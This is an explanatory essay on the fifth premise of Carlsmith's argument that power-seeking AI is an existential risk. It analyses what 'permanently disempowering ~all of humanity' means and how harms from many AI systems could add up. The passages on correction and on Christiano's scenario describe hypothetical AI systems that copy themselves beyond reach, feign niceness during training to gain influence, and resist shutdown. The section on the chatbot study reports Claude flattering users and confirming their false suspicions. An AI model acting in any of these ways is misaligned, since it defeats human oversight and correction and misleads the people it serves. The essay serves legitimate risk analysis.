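# Permanent Disempowerment of Nearly All Humanity: The Threshold in the Fifth Premise of the Power-Seeking AI Argument

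## The fifth premise and its place in the six-step argument

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, released a long report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* An existential risk is, roughly, a risk to humanity's entire long-term future, and many people had already argued that advanced AI poses one. Carlsmith set out what he saw as the core of their case in six premises and gave each a rough probability, so that people who disagreed could find out where. The fifth premise is that AI systems' unintended power-seeking will grow in scale until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.

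Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it may make a system harder to stop over time, while other kinds of AI failure seem easier to contain. A system that doesn't try to gain power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it.

All six premises carry the date 2070, and each is conditional on the ones before it. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power works in the world. Carlsmith calls these APS systems.
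2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
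6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is conditional on the earlier premises. It is his estimate of the probability that the harm escalates until nearly everyone loses power, assuming that APS systems exist, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones, and that the unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

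Step five sets a much higher threshold than step four. Carlsmith equates the trillion dollars of damage in step four to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. AI systems could therefore cause many times the damage in step four while people remained firmly in charge.

### The terms

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model covers the effects of gaining and keeping power, so that it could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen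 if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it isn't an APS system because its model covers only the game. A language model doesn't qualify just by writing a good business plan on request, since it might write the plan without using it to achieve anything.

Carlsmith deliberately defines APS systems to require less than superintelligence. He wanted the definition to pick out systems whose power-seeking, in aggregate, would be worth taking seriously as a route to disempowering nearly everyone, so the outcome in the fifth premise shaped a definition in the first. But he concedes that the definition includes some systems that wouldn't be much of a threat even all together, so the existence of APS systems doesn't settle how far their power-seeking could go.

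Misaligned behaviour, in Carlsmith's sense, is behaviour that designers didn't intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent rather than misaligned. Carlsmith contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve, because its objectives are wrong. That system is misaligned, and people may suffer as a result, but it isn't trying to gain control of anything. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways designers didn't intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. The grid system would be doing this if it hacked into extra computers to improve its routing, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it. "Power" here means whatever helps with a wide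 range of goals, such as money, computing hardware or influence over people. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous test for when objectives are to blame, and relies on the intuitive distinction.

A system is deployed when it leaves its developers' testing environment and gains influence in the real world, even if it only gives advice that people follow. Carlsmith treats this as a single moment for simplicity, though he knows it can be gradual. If a system gains this influence by breaking out of its training environment, he calls it unintentional deployment.

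What happens next depends on correction, which means that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. In Carlsmith's example of an easy case, a lab notices that an AI system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In his hard case, the system has already hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

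### The premise word by word

The fifth premise is that some of the misaligned power-seeking described in the fourth premise "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". The tilde means "approximately". Five parts of the premise need interpretation.

The first element of the premise is the cause, "this misaligned power-seeking". Humans have to lose power to systems that seek it because their objectives are wrong, so losing power in a world full of AI isn't enough. Carlsmith does define this part, though the definition has the weakness about objectives just mentioned.

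"In aggregate" means that the effects of many systems are added together. Elsewhere in his report, Carlsmith explains the premise as nearly all humans ending up disempowered "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He doesn't say how to add the effects, especially when the systems compete with one another.

"Disempowering" is the least defined of the five words, though the premise depends on it most. It doesn't have to mean killing. Carlsmith usually compares disempowered humans to chimpanzees, which still exist but have very little say in what happens to them.

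"~All" allows for exceptions without specifying how many, or whether it matters who they are. "Permanently" raises a different problem, because it concerns the time after the loss. Someone in 2070 might see clearly that humans had lost power and still not know whether the fifth premise had come true.

Carlsmith doesn't think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market. He encourages others to sharpen them, but warns that very precise versions can artificially narrow the set of scenarios they cover. Two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, even if each can keep to one interpretation throughout the argument. He suggests that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the separate premises. That seems optimistic, because "permanent" and "disempowerment" are two of the vaguest words in the argument.

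### Shorter versions

The premise also appears in shorter forms. The abstract of the 2021 report puts it as "this problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity". In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version of the report less than half as long as the original. That version came out in September 2025 as a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection about the moral importance of the far future.

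David Thorstad, an editor of that collection, is also a critic of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reproduces the chapter's six premises and notes only two changes. He added labels and no longer made each premise conditional on the previous one. The fifth premise in his list matches the 2021 abstract word for word.

| Where | The outcome | Missing from the full premise |
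|---|---|---|
| Full premise, 2021 | "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | nothing |
| Abstract, 2021 | "the full disempowerment of humanity" | "in aggregate", "~all", "permanently" |
| Discussion of the sixth premise, 2021 | "the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of ~all humans" | "in aggregate" |
| Three-premise version in the appendix, 2021 | humans disempowered "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe" | "in aggregate", "~all", "permanently" |
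| Oxford chapter, 2025, as Thorstad gives it | "the full disempowerment of humanity" | "in aggregate", "~all", "permanently" |

The appendix defines the threshold as whatever amount of disempowerment an existential catastrophe requires. This is tidy, but it merges the fifth premise with the sixth, so a reader can no longer accept that humans would lose power while doubting that this would be an existential catastrophe.

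Replacing "~all" with "full" makes the premise ambiguous. If "full" refers to how many people lose power, the premise is stricter, since it would be false if even a few people kept theirs. But "full" could also refer to how much power each person loses, which is a different condition. Dropping "permanently" loosens the premise, because a total loss of power that people reversed ten years later would now count. The sixth premise then becomes harder to believe, since a humanity that has recovered may still have its long-term future ahead of it.

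There is little sign that Carlsmith meant any of this as a change of view. The short wording and the full one appeared together in 2021. The conclusion of the shortened text, which Carlsmith quoted in 2023, still expresses the fear of seeing the human species "permanently and involuntarily disempowered". Thorstad works from the short wording but restores "permanent" in several, though not all, of his own descriptions of the outcome. The 2025 chapter is best read as a looser restatement of the threshold, with the 2021 text remaining authoritative.

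Dropping "in aggregate" may have mattered more. Thorstad says the argument depends on a strong claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He finds this implausible without much better arguments than those offered. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, let alone try to rule the world. His requirement reads most naturally as a claim about how far each agent would go. If so, it may be stronger than Carlsmith needs. If many systems each took a moderate amount of power, they could in principle produce the outcome in the 2021 premise, even if none aimed to control humanity. Thorstad's doubts about whether AI systems would be that ruthless would still matter,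 but they would apply to less extreme behaviour.

Popular introductions can be even looser. The corresponding claim in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is that such systems could successfully disempower humanity, with none of the qualifiers.

### Correction as the evidence for the premise

Carlsmith gives his evidence for the fifth premise in "Correction", the sixth section of the 2021 report. By that point he has argued that people may well deploy systems that go on to seek power in unintended ways. He has yet to address whether those systems succeed, and on what scale.

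Carlsmith thinks humans might well be able to stop power-seeking AI systems. Early, weak systems would probably misbehave in ways that people could catch, and these "warning shots" would be important evidence of the problem and might draw more attention to it. A system that sought power would also be far from having it, since it might need computing hardware, money, human workers or automated factories. It would have to get these despite better cyberdefences than those of 2021 and other AI systems helping the defenders. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, or even global bans. He points out that countries have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear accidents led some of them to use much less nuclear power than they might have.

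Carlsmith gives several reasons why noticing the problem may not fix it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting which attempts at power-seeking people would catch, so warning signs could become rarer without the systems being any safer. Some developers may continue despite the warnings, for profit or out of fear of a rival, and if safe systems cost more or do less, cautious developers fall behind. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change, where emissions were still a problem in 2021 even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Correction could also fail because AI capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or because a deployed system behaves well for years while waiting for a better opportunity to seek power.

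These are analogies and plausible mechanisms, and Carlsmith calls the discussion of mechanisms speculative. They bear more directly on whether correction would fail than on how far the failure would go, and the fifth premise depends on both. If nobody can get rid of the system that has copied itself onto computers all over the world, correction has failed in that case. But people might still run their governments, grow their food and make their own decisions, even if the system remained a dangerous and expensive problem on the internet. For the fifth premise to be true, failures like this one have to add up to a permanent loss of power for nearly everyone.

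Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect that initial seizures of power by AI systems would lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. Systems with long-term goals that have already taken power without being stopped would have an incentive to take more, and they would have further chances to do so as long as they remained. He also describes a world in which basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. He writes that the human position in that world seems "tenuous". That is reasonable, but people in a tenuous position still have some power.

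## What it means for humanity to be disempowered

Carlsmith defines power but not disempowerment. He comes closest in a comparison with chimpanzees, which he points out are disempowered relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Similarly, AI systems could disempower humans without any one system dominating the rest. The comparison is less helpful for understanding what that disempowerment would consist of.

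People can put a chimpanzee in a cage, cut down the forest it lives in, or decide whether its species survives. These are different kinds of power, and a chimpanzee can suffer from one without the others. A chimpanzee in a well-run reserve finds food, raises its young and competes for rank in its group, probably much as its ancestors did, but it has no influence over the government that runs the reserve. Whether it is disempowered depends on the kind of power in question.

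Carlsmith also describes disempowerment in relative terms, worrying that humans will end up disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created", but a group can be weaker than another without being powerless. Luxembourg has far less power than the United States and still governs itself. For the fifth premise to describe a catastrophe, humans have to end up much worse off than Luxembourg. This fits Carlsmith's text, since he treats humans sharing power with misaligned systems as something short of "losing power entirely".

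An obvious way to fill the gap is to apply his definition of power to people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as "the capability to attain a wide variety of goals", and proposes that AI systems should try to raise an aggregate measure of it, spread fairly across people and over time. On this approach, humanity loses power when people can no longer achieve many of the things they might want. This is sensible but incomplete, because the measure is built from what each individual can achieve, and the proposal leaves for later research how far people can affect one another's power. The measure could probably stay high in a society where everyone lived well but nobody had any influence over its direction.

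### Three forms of disempowerment

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, distinguished the senses of disempowerment that the chimpanzee comparison conflates in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. He then asked whether humans would lose power as a result. He has doubts about this starting point, and guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

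He begins with two notions of power. Power-over is, roughly, the ability to get others to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things.

Someone can hold power over other people without disempowering them. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He calls illegitimate power over people **domination**. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or ignore those interests when using it.

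Potential domination requires only the ability to control what others do, even if that ability is never used. A master who never gives an unwelcome order still dominates his servant in this sense. Bales thinks AI systems would probably dominate humans in the same way if they ran armies and economies and had no need to consider human interests, even if they left everyone alone. He regards that as fairly clear, so he focuses mostly on active domination, in which the systems actually control what people do.

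**Incapacitation** is a loss of power-to, particularly the capacity to build a good life. Incapacitated people struggle to get food and shelter, form relationships, or find meaning in what they do.

**Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It comes in degrees and applies to the species as a whole, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator decided civilisation's direction, however little say everyone else had.

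AI systems might also leave decisions to humans but shape what those humans believe and want. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar issues. That exclusion is hard to defend, because AI systems that chose the electorate's opinions would be deciding elections even if people still held them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes a broader view that fits such cases better, describing how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. In its example, people and institutions delegate one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until the institutions that could challenge those decisions no longer work.

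### Why a gain for AI need not be a loss for humans

A tempting argument holds that because AI systems will gain power, humans will lose it. It assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and that humans are the obvious candidates.

Bales shows that this argument switches between the two notions of power. The first step is true of domination, which requires someone to dominate, but false of power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and so able to do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to. Carlsmith's definition is also about power-to, since it concerns what an agent can achieve and doesn't mention control over others. So the argument establishes that AI systems would gain power-to, but then relies on a fact about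 domination.

In a footnote, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem at all if human power rises along with the robot's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, humans can also lose control without any AI system gaining control of anything, because AI disrupts the things they depend on. Anyone arguing from AI power to human disempowerment therefore has to explain how the first would cause the second.

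### When humans would lose out

Bales finds two better arguments. AI systems might take power over people because doing so helps the systems achieve their goals, or they might gain and use power-to in ways that harm people as a side effect.

In the first argument, an AI system has reason to want power over humans so that it can use their labour and stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Whether such power would amount to active domination depends partly on the account of legitimacy. On one account that Bales takes from Allen, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. AI systems pursuing their own ends would therefore dominate people even if they treated them well. On another account, it is enough that people do in fact benefit, so a system that paid people good wages for their work might not dominate anyone.

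AI systems could also have power over people without ruining their lives. Working for an AI employer could leave someone better off. To protect itself, a system might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Bales thinks the outcome depends heavily on whether some AI systems have what he calls broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods and on a large scale. A trading system with a narrow goal might aim only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one trade. One with a broad goal would aim to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how.

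A system that had a broad goal and pursued it as far as possible would have reason to extract as much work from people as it could and to treat even slight human interference as a threat. Incapacitation would then be much more likely. Disenfranchisement would be too, because a system with plans for the distant future would have reason to direct civilisation's resources towards them. A system whose only goal was to get one trade right would have little use for control over civilisation. Bales treats whether AI systems will develop broad goals as an open empirical question.

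He qualifies this first argument in two ways. First, taking power over people makes sense only for systems in a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems couldn't do it, and much stronger ones would have little reason to, because they could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear from human resistance. If capabilities grow smoothly, AI systems should enter this range at some point, though they might later leave it, which would make the disempowerment temporary. But the range may not exist, since any system able to control humans might already be too capable to need to.

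The other qualification is that an AI system might not gain by using force. Countries sometimes fight for what other countries produce, but they often trade for it instead, because war is expensive and even the stronger side can lose. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have their own AI systems to help them. If several AI systems held comparable power, humans might ally with some against others. Trade can also make war less attractive, because war would interrupt it.

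Bales cites research by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, since each country then depends less on any one partner. Applied to AI, this suggests that trade would keep the peace best if there were only one advanced system, but then humans would have no other system to ally with. Economic power can also be used to coerce, as critics accuse both the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road programme of doing. Still, if AI systems would do better by trading than by fighting, anyone who predicts severe disempowerment has to explain how trade would bring it about.

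Neither qualification applies to the second argument. AI systems might acquire land, energy, money or factories because these are useful. Sometimes this leaves nobody with less, as when a new mining technique increases the supply. But supplies that are easy to reach are limited, and stealing can be easier than producing. A system with an unbounded goal and the ability to take nearly everything would have reason to take what people need to live, even if it had no use for their obedience or labour and no need to prevent their resistance. This is also closer to what happened to chimpanzees. People cleared the forests mostly for land and timber, with no particular interest in controlling the animals.

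The same process could disenfranchise humans while leaving them comfortable. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The systems might leave Earth alone out of slight concern for people, or because humans had weapons that would make an attack too damaging to the systems. Humans would run their own planet but have no say in almost everything else that happened in the galaxy.

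He ends with ten claims that bear on how likely this is. Four are that some systems will be goal-driven, that some of their goals will be broad, that humans won't control those goals well enough to make them safe, and that the goals will favour seeking power. Three concern the systems' advantages, which are greater ability, greater numbers, and the power that people will hand over voluntarily. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems will gain power in settings where humans lose power as a result. Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten to be true, and it wouldn't be certain even if they were.

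Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful. He accepts that the case is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than humans and pursue broad goals without limit, as the best-known pessimists, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, suppose. In 2024 he judged the arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

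Some of the ten claims matter more to the fifth premise than others. The Goldilocks zone and the advantage of force matter only if AI systems need to control people, which the second argument does not assume. Greater AI capability may weaken the case for controlling people, but it makes taking their resources easier. The fifth premise depends more on the assumption about broad goals. If every system's goals were modest, each would have little reason to take over civilisation, and the case for disempowerment would depend on many small gains adding up.

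### Extinction, and a definition with permanence built in

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, defines permanent disempowerment as humanity being permanently unable to determine its own future. Extinction is one instance, and the one he thinks most likely. If humans survive, he expects them to stand to AI systems as chimpanzees stand to humans. The systems would form their goals without regard to human wishes and would decide the conditions in which people lived. To count as disempowerment, the systems would have to actually do this, not merely be able to, so Dung's definition excludes the potential form of domination.

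Of Bales's three forms, disenfranchisement comes closest to Dung's definition, but it needn't be permanent, and it concerns the future of civilisation rather than humanity's own future. If AI systems took over the rest of the galaxy and left humans in charge of Earth, humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but it would arguably still determine its own future and would certainly still decide its own living conditions.

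How to count extinction is mostly a matter of definition, but the choice affects the probabilities. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one way in which AI systems could disempower humans, alongside coercion and widespread destruction, and says that a system might instead gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Bales sets extinction aside, though he thinks it would normally bring disenfranchisement, since humans who no longer exist usually can't influence what happens. He allows an exception for cases where AI systems carry out a human plan after humans are gone. He also thinks disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, because people who want humanity to continue currently make many important decisions.

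Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of human agency as a broad event that can overlap with extinction, and the disempowerment of survivors as the part that doesn't overlap. This prevents double counting. If someone gives a 5% chance to permanent disempowerment of any kind, including a 3% chance of extinction, the total is 5%, not 8%. The fifth premise is best read in the same way, so that extinction caused by misaligned power-seeking counts as disempowerment, since everyone killed would also have lost power.

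### A comfortable population with no say

Suppose that in 2070 everyone has a good home, excellent medicine, and time for friends and work they enjoy. AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge run industry, research and defence. They decide which technologies to develop and whether civilisation spreads beyond Earth. People can object, but nothing they do will ever make a difference. The table compares this case with the one in which AI systems take the galaxy and humans keep Earth.

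| Sense of disempowerment | Comfort with no say | Humans keep only Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Domination, as an ability | Yes | Only if humans can't deter the AI systems |
| Domination, in active use | Depends on how the systems enforce their decisions | No, if they leave Earth alone |
| Incapacitation | No | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Yes | Largely |
| Dung's definition | Yes | Arguably not |
| Loss of control, as Chin and colleagues define it | Only over large-scale goals | Only over goals beyond Earth |

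Active domination is the hardest to judge in the comfortable case. Nobody forces these people to work, but the existing AI systems would presumably stop them from building a rival. That would be an exercise of power over them, and whether it was illegitimate would depend on the dispute about benefit. The systems would be protecting their own plans, so they dominate people if what matters is whom the power is meant to benefit, but perhaps not if it is enough that people live well as a result.

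Chin and colleagues help explain why the case seems both good and bad. They argue that control exists at different levels, so a person or group can lose it at one level and keep it at another. The comfortable population sets and achieves goals about homes, careers and friendships, but has no prospect of achieving any goal it might set for civilisation.

Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment explicitly covers people who are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. To avoid disempowerment, people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. They don't need to supervise every decision or understand every machine. Sienicki and Sienicki accept, however, that calling the loss existential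 involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

### The sense the sixth premise needs

Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, treats the existential catastrophe in the sixth premise as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. The fifth premise therefore has to describe a loss that affects those paths.

Incapacitation is too weak a standard for humanity's disempowerment. Suppose AI systems had taken so much that most people were poor, but human governments still controlled the law, the research institutes and the army. This would be terrible for the people living through it, but they would have some means of changing it, and a good long-term future might still be possible. Domination in the potential sense is also too weak. If AI systems could overrule human decisions but never did, humans would still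 choose civilisation's path, although that choice would be insecure.

Disenfranchisement is the form that directly concerns the choice of path, and it best fits what Carlsmith says he fears. He wants to keep humans from losing control before they are mature enough to understand the different paths and choose wisely among them, a loss that could happen even to people who lived very well. He doesn't rest his case on humans having a deep right to power over the AI systems they build, and he allows that sharing power with them may turn out to be right.

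So the fifth premise is best read as requiring near-total disenfranchisement. How comfortable or miserable people are doesn't determine whether they are disempowered. Bales's definition needs adjusting because it counts humanity as having influence even if only a single human dictator does, while the premise is about nearly all people. Almost nobody alive today has much individual influence over civilisation, but many people have some part in human institutions that can respond to them. Nearly everyone would have to lose that part for humanity to count as disempowered.

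Someone could accept the fifth premise, read as disenfranchisement, and still consistently reject the sixth, because a future in which humans had no say could be good if the AI systems in charge made it good. Carlsmith considers and rejects the idea that sufficiently intelligent systems would converge on the right objectives because those objectives are right. He finds other reasons for expecting convergence harder to assess, such as the forms of cooperation that intelligent agents might settle on. He also mentions, without examining it in depth, another ground for optimism, that the systems might themselves be conscious and feel pleasure. Extinction might not be an existential catastrophe either, since Sienicki and Sienicki class it as one on the assumption that no successors would carry on what mattered about humanity's future.

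The galaxy case shows the dependence on values especially clearly. If most of the future's value lies beyond Earth, humans lose most of it when AI systems take the galaxy and do nothing worthwhile with it. Someone who mainly wants people to be able to run a decent civilisation may find the same outcome perfectly acceptable. Bales says that some would deny it is disempowerment. He leaves the question somewhat open because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad the outcome is. He thinks this depends in turn on whether the AI systems' civilisation would be morally good, and on whether morality always demands more resources when more are available.

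### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Researchers also use "disempowerment" for something much smaller that they can already measure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) studied what it calls situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work.

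A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from none to severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. The model also checked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as users regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

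Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Sharma and colleagues calculated would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%, but none to value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

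In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. Users also gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some of these harms were serious. Users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude had confirmed their suspicions. But the rates don't measure how close humanity is to the threshold in the fifth premise, and a larger sample wouldn't change that, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately take a person's circumstances as given. In their framework, even a prisoner can be empowered by understanding the situation and acting on authentic values. The comfortable population with no say could therefore get a perfect score if its members understood how little influence they had and lived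 by their values within those limits. Conversely, people could believe many false things and still be in charge of civilisation, as they have been for most of history.

The researchers distinguish their subject from gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people throughout society and human influence declines. They describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive, but suggest a link between the two. If teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, and the assistants distort what those teams produce, important work could drift away from human values. The study doesn't measure whether this is happening.

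It doesn't measure AI power-seeking either. When Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, it most often did so by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought, which would tend to push different users in different directions. AI systems that shaped public opinion to control civilisation would have to push large numbers of people the same way. To find evidence of that, researchers would need to look for beliefs shifting in the same direction across many users, and for a system that gained power from the shift.

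## How power-seeking by many AI systems adds up

The fifth premise counts power-seeking "in aggregate", so it could come true without any single AI system gaining much power. When Carlsmith was writing, discussions of AI risk sometimes assumed that the main threat was one misaligned system dominating the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world unipolar. In a **multipolar scenario**, many actors or systems hold comparable power.

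Carlsmith's premise covers both, since what matters to him is whether humans "have been left out". So an argument that no system will ever pull far ahead of the rest doesn't show that people are safe.

He calls the human position "tenuous" in a world where nearly all of the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and these systems control most economic growth. Either condition would be much less worrying without the other. People would still have most of the economy to work with if the misaligned systems ran only a small part of it, and growth driven by AI would add to human power if the best systems did what people wanted. Because the second condition is about growth rather than existing wealth, a world could meet both while people still owned most of the land, factories and weapons.

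The fourth premise also uses an aggregate, a trillion dollars of damage, but power is harder to add up than dollars. For example, two AI systems that each command an army may cancel out each other's power. Carlsmith gives no rule for combining the power of different systems, so the most workable approach is to add up how much say over civilisation humans have lost to misaligned systems of any kind. Power held by systems that people control counts as human power.

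This also avoids having to count AI systems, which is difficult. Carlsmith allows one APS system to consist of many smaller systems working together, and Bales points out that what looks like many systems might be many running instances of one.

### Christiano's second scenario

Carlsmith claims that the misaligned behaviour of many uncoordinated systems "can add up to catastrophe", even if no single system or decision to deploy one is the cause. He compares this with carbon emissions. A company may expect a large profit from a new system and see only a small chance that it will seek power, with limited harm if it does, so deploying it can be sensible for the company. But when many companies make the same choice over many years, everyone bears the accumulated risk. Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a bad enough AI failure could quickly hurt the people who caused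 it.

For an example he cites the second of two scenarios by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, wanted to replace the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. (In his other scenario, society drifts towards whatever is easy to measure, and people lose influence without AI systems necessarily seeking it.)

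The second scenario begins in training. Developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep the ones that perform well. Some systems that understand the world well enough might seek influence for themselves, and they would perform well too, because that is how a system gains influence. If developers then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Christiano didn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but thought it very plausible that they would appear by default.

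At first, AI systems gain influence mostly by being useful. They make money for their owners, give reasonable-sounding policy advice and try to help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. People understand roughly what is going on but can't tell how large the overall risk is. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take expensive measures to reduce that risk.

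Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many automated systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system that once gained by playing along with human institutions may now do better by securing influence in whatever follows a breakdown. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few systems to go wrong. This enlarges the disturbance and pushes more systems into conditions unlike those in their training. Frightened people also make mistakes. When the crisis is over, the influence-seeking systems remain, and are probably too sophisticated for anyone to remove.

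The systems don't have to plan this together, because the same change in circumstances gives each of them a reason to stop cooperating. Christiano also describes a version without an obvious disaster, in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of automated institutions and may fail in the same way.

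Christiano offers a mechanism and comparisons to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, but no experiments. He accepts that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. Still, his scenario is a coherent example of humans losing control without any single system taking over, which is what Carlsmith needs.

### Harms, shares and cascades

Several processes in that story add up in different ways. In the simplest, harm accumulates. One AI system runs a fraud, another corrupts a company's records, and another copies itself onto untraceable computers. Carlsmith wrote replies in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner's (2021) review of his report for Open Philanthropy. In one reply, he says that people may well fail to correct power grabs like these, which would then join the world's many other problems.

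Harm of this kind can satisfy the fourth premise while people stay in charge. It would disempower them only if it weakened what they use to govern, such as courts, reliable records, communications and the means to enforce decisions. Total damage is therefore a poor guide to how close the threshold is, because a thousand thefts might matter less than one compromised military command system.

Shares of resources bear more directly on power, because people often can't use what an AI system has taken. In a footnote, Bales compares the danger to a plague of locusts, which strip an area of vegetation although each insect eats very little. Similarly, an AI system with modest goals would take too little to trouble anyone, but enough such systems could leave people without what they need. He doesn't pursue the comparison because he thinks modelling interactions among many systems would need its own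 paper.

The AI systems needn't take anything people already have. Suppose, for illustration, that humans and the systems they control start with 90% of the world's productive resources, and misaligned systems start with 10%. The human share grows by 2% a year and the misaligned share by 20%, so the two are equal in less than 14 years. After 27 years, humans hold only about 10% of the total, even though they have about 70% more than they started with. If Carlsmith's condition about who controls growth held for that long, misaligned systems would control nearly everything.

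In a cascade, each failure makes others more likely, so a small initial failure can have very large effects. For example, Carlsmith mentions that a misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity may stop cooperating once other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation enough to make the risk of getting caught worth taking.

The chance of everything failing together also depends on how alike the systems are. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of failing this year, again only as an illustration, one fails on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is about 65%, but the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten instead share a flaw that makes them fail together or not at all, the chance of any failure drops to 10%, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 10%. A world of identical systems would look safer in most years,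 and people would have fewer small failures to learn from.

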